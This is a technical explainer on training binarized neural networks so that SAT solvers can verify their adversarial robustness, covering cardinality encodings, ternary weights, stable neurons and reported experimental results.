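# Training binarized neural networks so that SAT solvers can verify them quickly

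## Binarized networks, exact verification and the formula a SAT solver receives

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights are all −1 or +1 and whose hidden neurons each output a single bit. Such networks suit phones and embedded devices because storing one bit per weight saves memory, and arithmetic on bits saves time and energy. The restriction also makes the network a logical circuit, which can be written exactly as a Boolean formula and given to a SAT solver. This is a program that finds an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true, or determines that none exists. If the formula describes the network making a certain kind of error, a satisfying assignment is an example of that error, and if there is none, the error cannot occur.

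Verification of this kind is exact, meaning that, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a real counterexample. Incomplete methods, which work on a simplified over-approximation of the network, run faster but on some inputs produce neither result. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes the defects of exact verifiers for ordinary, real-valued networks. One verifier needs hundreds of seconds to check a network that classifies an image in a few milliseconds. These verifiers also ignore rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, so an attacker can construct inputs that fool a network even after it has been verified as robust. BNNs avoid the rounding problem, but Jia and Rinard note that earlier BNN verifiers scaled even worse than verifiers for real-valued networks.

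Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, and the resulting network usually yields a formula that is too large to store or too hard to solve. Two papers from 2020 therefore tried to change the training. In *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for design choices that simplify the formula without reducing accuracy. Jia and Rinard (2020) combined solver-friendly training with a modified SAT solver in a system called EEV.

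### The BNN block and how it learns

A BNN is a chain of blocks, each of which takes a vector of bits and passes a new vector of bits to the next. Inside a block, every neuron first forms a weighted sum s of its inputs, with weights of −1 or +1. Batch normalization then rescales the sum:

z = α · (s − μ)/σ + γ

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over the current batch of examples, while gradient descent adjusts α and γ. All four are constants once training ends. The sign function then outputs +1 if z is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The last block omits the sign function and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A neuron in a fully connected layer receives all outputs of the previous layer, while one in a convolutional layer receives a small patch of them and shares its weights with neurons at other positions.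 The arithmetic is the same in both. ReLU, the usual activation function in deep learning, replaces negative numbers with zero. It is unsuitable here because its outputs would all binarize to 1, as *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) notes.

Ordinary gradient descent can't train such a network, because it uses derivatives to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an exact gradient would leave the weights unchanged. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) gets around this with the straight-through estimator, an idea from Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lectures. The training program keeps a real-valued copy r of every weight, and the network uses q = sign(r) on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the program takes the gradient with respect to q and applies it to r unchanged if r lies between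 −1 and 1, and sets it to zero otherwise. The same rule carries gradients back through the sign at each neuron's output. Jia and Rinard point out that the cut-off at ±1 amounts to computing the gradient as if the forward pass had clipped r to the range from −1 to 1 instead of taking its sign.

*Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) adds a step in which the program clips the real-valued weights themselves to that range, since they would otherwise grow very large without affecting the signs. After training, the program saves the binarized weights and discards the real-valued ones, as *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021) describes.

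The real-valued copies matter for verification because they have a magnitude as well as a sign. A copy that stays close to zero marks a connection the network may not need, and rounding it to 0 removes that connection from the formula. The surrogate gradient also matters because gradient-based attacks on a BNN rely on it too, and an attack that follows a poor gradient can miss an adversarial input that exists.

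### The robustness question

Most work on BNN verification is about whether small changes to the input can change the predicted class. A network F is robust at an image x with correct class c if F(x + τ) = c for every perturbation τ that changes each pixel by at most ε. The perturbed images x + τ form a box around x, called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

Papers measure ε on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. Narodytska and colleagues measure it in grey levels and use values from 1 to 20. Jia and Rinard scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. They use ε = 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, they use 2/255 and 8/255. On MNIST's original scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 0.3 is about 76 grey levels, nearly four times the largest value Narodytska and colleagues use.

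The query to the solver joins several statements with "and":

- every pixel lies within ε of its original value and within the valid range;
- the network maps these pixels to these scores;
- some class other than c has a higher score than c.

Any assignment that satisfies the whole formula gives an adversarial image, and if none exists, the network is robust at x. Only the pixel bounds and the class c change from one image to the next, so a verifier can build the part that encodes the network once and reuse it. The same part can be used, for example, to check whether two networks ever disagree or, with a program that counts satisfying assignments, to find what fraction of the permitted perturbations succeeds.

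Each solver query checks one image. Over a test set, researchers report natural accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly, and verifiable accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and for which the solver has proved that no permitted perturbation changes the class. Many papers also report accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the network's error and then moves the image back into the box. PGD accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack might succeed on more images. For a small convolutional BNN that Jia and Rinard trained against perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST, natural accuracy is 94.31%, PGD accuracy is 80.70% and verifiable accuracy is 66.42%. No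 query ran out of time, so about one test image in seven had an adversarial perturbation that 100 steps of PGD failed to find.

### A neuron as a counting constraint

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) introduced the encoding in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, published at the AAAI conference in 2018. They describe it as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. On a BNN with five fully connected layers, they could prove robustness or find an adversarial image for up to 95% of the images they considered. Both 2020 papers build on this construction, which turns every binarized neuron into a statement about how many of its inputs have the right value.

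The derivation is shortest with bits written as 0 and 1, the convention of Jia and Rinard. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs y = 1 exactly when

α · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

After training, everything here except the inputs is a constant. If α is positive, rearranging gives

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t, where t = μ − γσ/α.

All of batch normalization has collapsed into one threshold t. (If α is negative, the inequality turns round and the neuron switches on when the sum is at most t. If α is zero, the output never changes, and the sign of γ determines it.)

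The negative weights come next. An input with weight −1 contributes −x to the sum, and for a bit −x equals (not x) − 1: with x = 0 both sides are 0, and with x = 1 both are −1. So each negative weight turns into a plus sign in front of the negated bit, together with a constant −1 that moves to the right-hand side. With N negative weights, the condition reads

l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ t + N,

where each lⱼ is either xⱼ or (not xⱼ). Logicians call such a variable or negated variable a literal. The left side is a whole number, so rounding the right side up to b = ⌈t + N⌉ loses nothing. The neuron is now the statement "y is true exactly when at least b of these n literals are true". This is a reified cardinality constraint. It is a cardinality constraint because it counts, and "reified" means that the truth of the count is itself a variable, y, which the next layer takes as an input. The number b is the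 cardinality bound. The real-valued constants of batch normalization have disappeared from the formula without any approximation.

Narodytska and colleagues work through a block with three inputs and two neurons. They write bits as −1 and +1, which adds one substitution, u = 2x − 1. The first neuron has weights (1, −1, 1) and constants α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.1, so it outputs +1 when

0.1 · (u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0, or more simply u₁ − u₂ + u₃ ≥ 0.

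In terms of x₁, x₂ and x₃, this becomes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1/2. Replacing −x₂ with (not x₂) − 1 gives x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 3/2. The left side counts true literals, so it is a whole number, and the neuron is on exactly when at least 2 of the 3 literals x₁, (not x₂) and x₃ are true.

The second neuron has weights (−1, −1, 1), μ = −1 and γ = 0.2, with α and σ as before. The same steps give −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ −2 and then (not x₁) + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 0. The count on the left is never negative, so this neuron is on for every input and can be a constant in the formula.

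The general formula printed in the 2020 paper has a sign error. It subtracts the number of negative weights, but the derivation adds it, as *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* correctly does. With the printed sign, the first neuron would need "at least 0 of 3" and would always be on, although the input (−1, +1, −1) switches it off.

The example's output layer scores two classes, A and B. If v₁ and v₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, A's score is v₁ − v₂ + 0.5 and B's is −v₁ − v₂ − 0.1. A's score minus B's is 2v₁ + 0.6, so the network predicts A exactly when the first neuron is on.

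### Clauses, propagation and learning

SAT solvers accept formulas in a standard form, conjunctive normal form. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a formula is a set of clauses joined by "and", so an assignment has to make at least one literal true in every clause. The first neuron of the example takes six clauses. Write l₁, l₂ and l₃ for its three literals. If y is true, then any two of them include a true one:

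(not y or l₁ or l₂), (not y or l₁ or l₃), (not y or l₂ or l₃).

If any two are true, then y is true as well:

(y or not l₁ or not l₂), (y or not l₁ or not l₃), (y or not l₂ or not l₃).

For the input x = (1, 0, 1), all three literals are true and the network predicts A. An attack has to produce B, so the query adds the clause (not y). Suppose that ε is large enough to flip x₁ and x₂ but too small to flip x₃, so l₃ stays true. In the clause (y or not l₁ or not l₃), y and not l₃ are already false, so l₁ must be false. In the same way, (y or not l₂ or not l₃) forces l₂ to be false. The result is the adversarial input x = (0, 1, 1). The solver found it by unit propagation, which means finding a clause in which all literals but one are false and making the remaining literal true.

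If ε allows only x₁ to flip, then l₂ and l₃ both stay true, and every literal in the clause (y or not l₂ or not l₃) is false, which is a conflict. The solver reached this conflict without guessing the value of any variable, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the network is robust at this input.

On real formulas, propagation usually stops before it determines whether the formula is satisfiable. The solver then picks an undecided variable, assigns it a trial value and propagates again. If a conflict follows, the solver traces the chain of propagations back to the trial values responsible and adds a new clause that rules out their combination. Suppose the solver had tried x₃ = true, x₇ = false and x₂₀ = true, and x₇ played no part in the conflict. The learned clause is (not x₃ or not x₂₀), which prevents the solver from setting both x₃ and x₂₀ to true again. This method, called conflict-driven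 clause learning, is used in most modern SAT solvers and works well when conflicts come early and involve few trial values. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of clauses.

### How large the formula becomes

Six clauses were enough for three inputs. The same direct translation of "at least 392 of 784" would need a clause for every set of 393 literals, which is more than 10²³⁴ clauses. Both papers by Narodytska and her co-authors therefore use the sequential counter, which Carsten Sinz published in 2005. It introduces an auxiliary variable r(i, j) with the meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true" and defines each one from its neighbours:

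r(i, j) is true exactly when r(i−1, j) is true, or when lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1) are both true.

The variable r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens when at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or when at least j − 1 of them are and the ith is true as well. The last variable, r(n, b), holds the answer, and the formula sets y equal to it. Since i runs up to n and j up to b, one neuron needs on the order of n·b auxiliary variables, and each definition takes about four clauses. The three-input neuron would need six variables, which is more trouble than the direct translation, but at realistic sizes the counter makes a formula possible when the direct translation can't. Other translations are smaller, such as cardinality networks, whose size grows with n·(log b)².

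The network that Narodytska and colleagues wanted to verify in 2020 has 784 inputs, one per pixel, hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has 623,000 weights, 392,000 of them in the first layer. Ordinary binarized training sets none of them to zero, so every neuron in the first layer has all 784 literals in its constraint. The bound tends to lie near half of that number. With bits of −1 and +1, a literal is true when the input bit and the weight have the same sign, and the weighted sum is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. A neuron whose threshold on that sum is close to zero switches on at about 392 agreements. A bound near half also requires the most counting, because a constraint with a higher bound can count the false literals instead.

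For one such neuron, the counter needs 784 × 392 = 307,328 auxiliary variables and roughly 1.2 million clauses. Five hundred such neurons need about 154 million variables, and the second layer, with 300 neurons of 500 literals each, would add about 37 million if its bounds are also half the number of inputs. These are rough upper figures, because pixels that cannot cross their threshold within ε act as constants and shorten the first layer's counters. The saving is smaller in deeper layers, since a hidden neuron becomes constant only if the inputs that can still change cannot move its count across the bound.

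In principle, the neurons of a layer could share some of this counting, because they all have the same inputs. In the example block, both neurons have weight −1 on x₂ and +1 on x₃, so they could use the same partial count of those two literals. Narodytska and colleagues expect sharing to help little in a standard BNN, where the signs follow no pattern from one neuron to the next.

Their experiments support the arithmetic. They trained the network on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on a version of MNIST with a background behind the digits. They then used the solver Glucose to search for adversarial images, with 100 test cases at each perturbation size. They allowed 100 seconds per query and abandoned any encoding that took more than 10 gigabytes of memory to generate. The dense networks classified reasonably well, with 96.5% test accuracy on MNIST, but the solver decided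 none of the queries on any of the three datasets, mostly because the memory limit was reached before the time limit. This is consistent with the 2018 result, since the new network was three to ten times the size of those in earlier work.

The trained network determines both factors in n·b. A weight of 0 removes a literal from the list, which reduces n, and training can also keep the bound b small.

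### Why the solver infers so little

A formula that fits into memory can still be very hard, because of the word "exactly" in "y is true exactly when". Narodytska and colleagues show the effect with a constraint on three literals:

y is true exactly when at least 2 of (not x₁), (not x₂), x₃ are true.

Suppose that x₁ = 1, which makes the first literal false, while x₂, x₃ and y are still unassigned. Propagation then deduces nothing, because y can take the matching value whatever x₂ and x₃ are. If the formula instead required at least two true literals, both remaining literals would have to be true, so the solver could immediately set x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 and finish.

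The difficulty grows with the number of inputs. The constraint determines y only once b literals are true or n − b + 1 are false. With n = 784 and b = 392, at least 392 of the neuron's inputs need values before y is determined, and nearly all 784 do if true and false literals are equally common. Fixing y first helps less than the small example suggests. If y is true, the remaining literals are determined only after 392 others are false.

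Almost every constraint in the formula has this shape, in every layer. The constraints that encode the network can be satisfied for any image, because every input has some output. Contradictions arise only when the pixel bounds are combined with the requirement that the output be a wrong class, and all the hidden layers lie between the two. The solver therefore has to make many trial assignments before it reaches a conflict, and a clause learned from a conflict with many causes rules out only a small part of the search space. A solver that handles cardinality constraints directly doesn't need the auxiliary variables, but the equivalence remains. The equivalence is unnecessary only for a neuron whose output is the same for every permitted input, like the second neuron in the worked example. The formula then needs no count for that neuron, and the next layer receives a constant.

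### The test networks

Jia and Rinard evaluate their methods on three architectures. MNIST-MLP has the same layer sizes as the 623,000-weight network of Narodytska and colleagues. The two convolutional networks, conv-small and conv-large, are binarized versions of networks that Xiao and colleagues used in 2019 for exact verification with real-valued weights, so binarized and real-valued verification can be compared on the same layout. The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes for MNIST images and include any weights that training sets to zero.

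| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MLP | none | 500, 300, 200, 100, 10 | 623,000 |
| conv-small | 16 and 32 channels, 4 × 4 filters, stride 2 | 100, 10 | about 166,000 |
| conv-large | 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels, with 3 × 3, 4 × 4, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 filters; stride 2 for the 4 × 4 filters | 512, 512, 10 | about 1.97 million |

A channel is the set of outputs that one filter produces as it moves over the image, and a stride of 2 means that it moves two pixels at a time. For these networks, the number of weights does not predict the size of the formula well, because a filter produces a separate constraint at every position where it is applied. The second layer of conv-small has only 8,192 weights, but on an MNIST image each of its 32 filters is applied at 49 positions, producing 1,568 constraints with up to 256 literals each. The fully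 connected layer after it has 156,800 weights but produces 100 constraints.

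## Ternary weights: removing connections during training

An input with weight 0 drops out of a neuron's count, so the most direct way to shorten a constraint is to let training set weights to 0. Narodytska and colleagues do this by changing how the training program rounds each weight. Ordinary binarized training takes the sign of the real-valued copy w. Their rule, called ternary quantization, is

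a = sign(w) if |w| ≥ T, and a = 0 otherwise,

where T is a fixed threshold. With T = 0.04, copies of 0.31, −0.12 and 0.02 become 1, −1 and 0.

The training program applies the rule on every forward pass, so the network is already sparse while it learns, and the remaining weights adapt to the missing connections. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the real-valued copy of a weight that is currently 0, so the connection returns if the copy grows past T. The method resembles the lottery-ticket procedure that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019, but that procedure separates training from pruning. It trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values and trains again. Jia and Rinard point out that repeated pruning and retraining is especially computationally demanding when each round includes adversarial training.

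### Choosing the threshold

Narodytska and colleagues fixed T rather than learning it along with the weights, because earlier work on BNNs had found that the real-valued copies gather around −1, 0 and 1 during training. They set T to a quantile of the weights of a trained dense BNN, choosing a quantile between 60% and 80% based on the dataset and the accuracy of the resulting network. This gave 0.04 for MNIST and 0.03 for both Fashion-MNIST and MNIST with a background. If the quantile refers to the sizes of the weights, such a threshold would remove 60–80% of the dense network's connections. In the networks trained with the rule, 93–95% of the weights were zero, so T alone does not determine the sparsity.

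Before binarized training began, the researchers set the real-valued copies to the weights of a trained full-precision network. The copies therefore start with informative sizes, and a connection that the full-precision network barely used is likely to start below T.

In some runs they also added an L1 penalty, a term in the training error proportional to the sum of |w| over all weights. It pulls every copy towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. A weight that does little to reduce the classification error therefore falls below the threshold and is removed.

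Raising T and strengthening the penalty have much the same effect, and Jia and Rinard consider it a drawback that the two have to be tuned together. Their experiments show how much the tuning matters. They trained conv-small with ternary weights on MNIST against perturbations of 0.3, using two strengths of weight decay, which also shrinks weights. With the weaker setting, 80% of the weights were zero and test accuracy was 94.72%, but their solver took an average of 187 seconds per image. With the stronger setting, 93% of the weights were zero and the average fell to 0.005 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 89.53%.

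### What a zero does to the formula

The first neuron of the worked example has weights (1, −1, 1) and is on exactly when at least 2 of x₁, (not x₂) and x₃ are true. Suppose that ternary quantization changes the weights to (1, 0, 0) and leaves the batch normalization constants as they were. The neuron is then on when

0.1 · (u₁ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0, or more simply u₁ ≥ 0,

which means x₁ = 1. The constraint has shrunk to the statement that y equals x₁. Two clauses express it instead of six, and a solver can do without them by writing x₁ wherever y occurs.

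The neuron also computes a different function now. For the input (1, 0, 1), the dense neuron stayed on when only x₁ flipped, because the other two literals were still true. The same flip turns the sparse neuron off and changes the prediction from A to B. Verification is easier, but the network is less robust at this input.

In larger networks, removing connections shrinks the formula more than proportionally. Halving a neuron's inputs also roughly halves the bound b, so its sequential counter shrinks to a quarter of its size. Removing 95% of every neuron's inputs would make the formula about 400 times smaller. A neuron has 561 inputs on average in the dense 623,000-weight network, compared with about 29 in the sparse MNIST network, which has 32,000 non-zero weights.

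Short constraints also help during the search. If a constraint has 29 literals and a bound of 15, the solver can determine y once 15 to 29 inputs have values. A typical first-layer neuron of the dense network needs at least 392.

### Double counting in the last layer

Zero weights complicate the last layer, where the formula has to express which of two classes has the higher score. Both scores are weighted sums of the same bits, so each bit's weight in the comparison is the difference between its two weights. If all weights are −1 or +1, this difference is −2, 0 or 2, and dividing by 2 leaves an ordinary count. If some weights are 0, the difference can also be −1 or 1, and dividing by 2 no longer leaves an ordinary count because some bits count twice as much as others.

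Take the example network again and change A's weights from (1, −1) to (1, 0). A's score is then v₁ + 0.5 and B's is still −v₁ − v₂ − 0.1, so A wins when 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ −0.6. With p₁ and p₂ as the same two outputs written as 0 or 1, this becomes

2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1.2, and therefore 2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 2,

because the left side is a whole number. A cardinality constraint can only count literals, not weight them. Narodytska and colleagues therefore introduce a duplicate variable p₁′, require it to equal p₁, and ask for at least 2 of p₁, p₁′ and p₂. The coefficients never exceed 2 in size, so one duplicate per bit is always enough. For the 100 inputs to the last layer of their test network, a comparison has at most 200 literals.

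### Accuracy and formula size

Narodytska and colleagues tested the sparse networks with the same layer sizes and limits as the dense ones, for which the solver had decided no queries. Glucose decided at least 95% of the sparse networks' queries within the 100-second limit in all but one setting. The L1 penalty shortened solving times greatly on MNIST and slightly on the other two datasets. A further penalty in the same paper, which encourages stable neurons, sped up solving by another factor of three to six.

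The formula sizes in the table are averages at ε = 5 grey levels. The table omits sizes for the dense networks, most of whose encodings exceeded the memory limit.

| Dataset | Weights | Test accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | dense | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – |
| MNIST | ternary | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| MNIST | ternary + L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
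| Fashion-MNIST | dense | 82.1% | 623,000 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | ternary | 84.1% | 37,000 | 34,000 | 116,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ternary + L1 | 83.7% | 35,000 | 34,000 | 115,000 |
| MNIST with background | dense | 74.3% | 623,000 | – | – |
| MNIST with background | ternary | 78.2% | 41,000 | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| MNIST with background | ternary + L1 | 78.4% | 36,000 | 17,000 | 53,000 |

Narodytska and colleagues claim in their abstract to simplify the network "without sacrificing accuracy", and their results for plain ternary quantization come close to supporting this. Accuracy on MNIST falls by 0.1 percentage points, or ten images out of 10,000. On the two harder datasets, the sparse networks are 2 and 4 points more accurate than the dense ones. The paper does not explain the gain. One plausible reason is that every pixel shifts a dense neuron's sum by 1, even a background pixel that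 carries no information about the digit, whereas a ternary neuron can give that pixel a weight of zero. With the L1 penalty, accuracy on MNIST falls to half a point below that of the dense network.

The number of non-zero weights poorly predicts the size of the formula. On MNIST, the L1 penalty removes three eighths of the remaining weights, and the number of variables falls by a factor of eight. If the weights had disappeared evenly and the bounds had fallen with them, the factor would be about 2.5. The sparse network for MNIST with a background has more weights than the one for plain MNIST, yet its formula is less than half the size. Formula size depends on n·b summed over the neurons, so a few neurons with many inputs and high bounds can account for most of a formula. It also depends on the number of pixels that can cross their threshold within ε. Narodytska and colleagues give only totals,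 which don't show how much each of these contributes.

Sparsity had no consistent effect on robustness. For the MNIST network with the L1 penalty, the solver found adversarial images in 13 of 100 test cases at ε = 5, fewer than without the penalty. On the other two datasets, the penalty made little difference.

Jia and Rinard later trained the same layout with a different method of learning which weights should be zero, and reached 97.14% on MNIST with 18,000 non-zero weights. They compare this with the 95.2% that Narodytska and colleagues reached with 20,000 weights, using both the L1 penalty and the stability penalty. The network with the L1 penalty alone also has 20,000 weights and reaches 96.0%, which reduces the gap from 1.9 points to 1.1. The inputs may explain part of the remaining gap, since Jia and Rinard divided the grey scale into steps of 0.1, while the 2020 networks used only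 black and white.

All of these networks are fully connected. In convolutional networks, ternary quantization leaves the convolutional layers much denser than the other layers, which limits the speedup.

### Counting the successful perturbations

Narodytska and colleagues also estimated the share of permitted perturbations that change the class, because a proof or a counterexample does not show how common adversarial inputs are. They used ApproxMC3, a program that approximately counts the satisfying assignments of a formula. It uses random hash functions to divide the assignments into cells of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one small cell with a SAT solver, and multiplies by the number of cells. The estimate has a guaranteed error bound that holds with a chosen probability. ApproxMC3 can also restrict the count to the variables for the input pixels, so that each adversarial input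 counts once, however many auxiliary variables the encoding adds.

Counting adversarial perturbations is harder than finding one, because the counting program, ApproxMC3, has to call the SAT solver many times. The researchers allowed 600 seconds per image at ε = 5 and included only images already known to have an adversarial perturbation. With plain ternary weights, ApproxMC3 finished for 71% of these images on MNIST, 87% on Fashion-MNIST and 95% on MNIST with a background. With the L1 penalty, it finished for 100%, 87% and 98%. The paper reports an average of 80%, which is lower than the unweighted mean of about 90% over all its sparse networks. The estimated share of perturbations that succeeded was 4–7% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 17% on MNIST with a background. These are shares of black-and-white pixel patterns, because the count runs over the binarized input.

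For comparison, the paper cites *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), in which Teodora Baluta and colleagues introduced counting for BNNs, but it understates their results. It says the earlier work took 24 hours for a network of about 50,000 parameters and left a large fraction of cases unsolved. Twenty-four hours was the time limit for each formula, and their tool solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within that limit and 93.2% within 12 hours. Most of the failures came from the largest network, which had 51,410 parameters. On that network, 17 of 30 images ran out of time when the attacker could flip five pixels, but none did when the attacker could flip at most two.

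Both groups used ApproxMC3, so the counting program does not explain the difference, but the problems they solved were different. Baluta and colleagues shrank the images to 10 × 10 black and white pixels and let the attacker flip a few of them anywhere. Narodytska and colleagues kept all 784 pixels but let the attacker flip only those whose grey value lay within ε of the binarization threshold. Sparse training made counting feasible for a network whose dense size was 12 times as large. The 24 hours and 10 minutes are time limits, so their ratio does not measure the speedup.

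### How large the speedup is

Narodytska and colleagues claim a 10- to 20-fold speedup over earlier results, for both verification and counting. They compared their times with published times for other networks, because runs on a dense version of their own network never finished.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* is the baseline for verification. Its network had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons and about 198,000 weights, less than a third as many as the 2020 network. On MNIST, the plain SAT method solved 180 to 191 of 200 images within the 300-second limit, averaging 77 to 80 seconds per solved case. A 10- to 20-fold speedup over these averages would mean 4 to 8 seconds per image. The 2018 paper also tested a second method, which searched the first block separately from the rest of the network and averaged 34 to 36 seconds. Compared with that method,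 4 to 8 seconds would be a speedup of only about four to nine times.

The newer network is larger and slightly more accurate (96.4% against 95.7% on MNIST), which makes the claim look cautious. But other differences make the ratio hard to interpret. The 2018 experiments used only correctly classified images, and they searched for changes to the half of the pixels that mattered most to the prediction before searching over all of them. The time limits and training procedures also differed. The figure of 10–20 is best read as a rough comparison between two papers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros.

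The same caution applies to the statement that the formulas are 50 times smaller than in 2018. The earlier formulas had 1.4 million variables on average, and those for MNIST had about 5 million clauses. The plain ternary network for MNIST reduces both figures by a factor of about 22. With the L1 penalty, the factors are 175 for variables and 250 for clauses.

The comparison within the 2020 paper is better evidence. With the same layers, datasets and limits, the solver went from deciding no queries on the dense networks to deciding nearly all of them on the sparse ones. This doesn't give a ratio of solving times, but the change is too large for differences in set-up to explain. The improvement doesn't depend on SAT solving either. On the same problems, CPLEX, which solves systems of linear inequalities over whole numbers, also failed on most of the dense networks and did much better on the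 sparse ones, though overall it was slower than Glucose and solved fewer cases.

### Sharing work between neurons

Ternary quantization shortens each constraint separately. Narodytska and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, two ways for neurons in the same layer to share parts of their counts, an idea the 2018 paper had listed as future work.

One proposal is to replace a layer's weight matrix with a butterfly matrix, a product of several very sparse matrices whose zeros follow a fixed pattern. In the usual form, each factor combines its inputs in pairs, and the next factor combines the results. Eight inputs need three steps, and every partial sum contributes to more than one output. The formula could encode each partial sum once and reuse it, instead of counting the same inputs again for every neuron. Researchers had used butterfly matrices to approximate ordinary real-valued matrices,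 and Narodytska and colleagues left open whether they can be combined with quantized weights.

The other proposal restricts each neuron's weights, which form one row of the matrix, to either 0 and 1 or −1 and 0, so that all its nonzero weights have the same sign. Two neurons with weights (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) could share a count of how many of x₁ and x₂ are true. A neuron with weights (−1, −1, 0, 0) could also use that count, since the number of false inputs among the two is 2 minus the number of true ones. Restricting the signs helps only if different neurons also keep the same groups of inputs, which ordinary training does not encourage. For this reason, Narodytska and colleagues considered a pattern of zeros fixed in advance more promising.

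## Stable neurons and the removal of neurons, filters and layers

A neuron is stable on an image if it outputs the same bit for every permitted perturbation of that image. A stable neuron needs no count. It can still help the network to classify, because it may output the other bit on a different image.

### Interval bounds in a binarized layer

To find stable neurons before encoding, a verifier computes a range for every neuron, starting from the permitted pixel values and moving forward layer by layer. With bits written as −1 and +1, an input xₜ to a hidden layer is either fixed, so that its lower bound lb(xₜ) equals its upper bound ub(xₜ), or free to take both values. A positive weight makes the smallest contribution when its input is at the lower bound, and a negative weight when its input is at the upper bound. For a neuron with weights a₁ to aₙ and weighted sum s, this gives

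lb(s) = Σ aₜ·lb(xₜ) over positive weights + Σ aₜ·ub(xₜ) over negative weights,

ub(s) = Σ aₜ·ub(xₜ) over positive weights + Σ aₜ·lb(xₜ) over negative weights.

Batch normalization converts the bounds on s into bounds on z. If α is positive, lb(z) = α · (lb(s) − μ)/σ + γ, and ub(z) follows from ub(s) in the same way. If α is negative, lb(z) is computed from ub(s) and ub(z) from lb(s). The neuron outputs +1 throughout the region if lb(z) is at least 0, and −1 if ub(z) is below 0. Otherwise the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and passes the range from −1 to +1 to the next layer.

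Narodytska and colleagues apply the formulas to the second neuron of the worked example, which has weights (−1, −1, 1), μ = −1 and γ = 0.2. Suppose that the bounds have already fixed u₁ and u₂ at −1, while u₃ is free. The sum then lies between 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so

lb(z) = 0.1 · (1 + 1) + 0.2 = 0.4 and ub(z) = 0.1 · (3 + 1) + 0.2 = 0.6.

Both are positive, so the neuron becomes the constant +1. This neuron would be constant even without the assumption about u₁ and u₂. For the same inputs, the first neuron, with weights (1, −1, 1), has z between −0.1 and 0.1, so its output depends on u₃ and it is unstable. Its constraint still gets shorter. One of its three literals is now false and another is true, so "at least 2 of 3" reduces to y = x₃.

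Counting literals gives the same test. If T of a neuron's n literals are certainly true and F are certainly false, the neuron is on when T ≥ b and off when n − F < b. A SAT solver reaches these conclusions by unit propagation from the pixel bounds, before it tries any value. Computing the bounds beforehand therefore finds no constant neurons that the solver would miss, but it avoids generating their counters, which helps when memory is the limit. However, the verifier can't reuse the simplified formula for other images or larger values of ε. Jia and Rinard instead leave these inferences to the solver.

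Interval bounds also miss some stable neurons because they treat a neuron's inputs as independent. If two inputs with weight +1 always have opposite values, their sum is 0, but the formulas give a range from −2 to 2.

### A training penalty for unstable neurons

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng et al., 2018) introduced a way to train real-valued networks to have more stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input stays positive throughout the region being verified, in which case it passes the input on unchanged, or stays negative, in which case it outputs 0. For each unstable neuron, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is therefore likely to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all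 unstable.

The product sign(ub)·sign(lb) is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one, but it is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function and added

−tanh(1 + ub·lb)

to the training error for every hidden neuron, multiplied by a common weight. Here lb and ub are the bounds on the neuron's value before its activation function. An interval from −2 to 2 has a product of −4 and a penalty close to 1. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 in the example has a penalty of about −0.85.

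For an unstable neuron, gradient descent reduces the penalty by moving both bounds towards zero. The bound nearer to zero has the larger gradient, because the derivative of the product of the bounds with respect to one bound is the other bound. But tanh levels off, so the penalty has almost no effect on neurons whose intervals extend far on both sides of zero.

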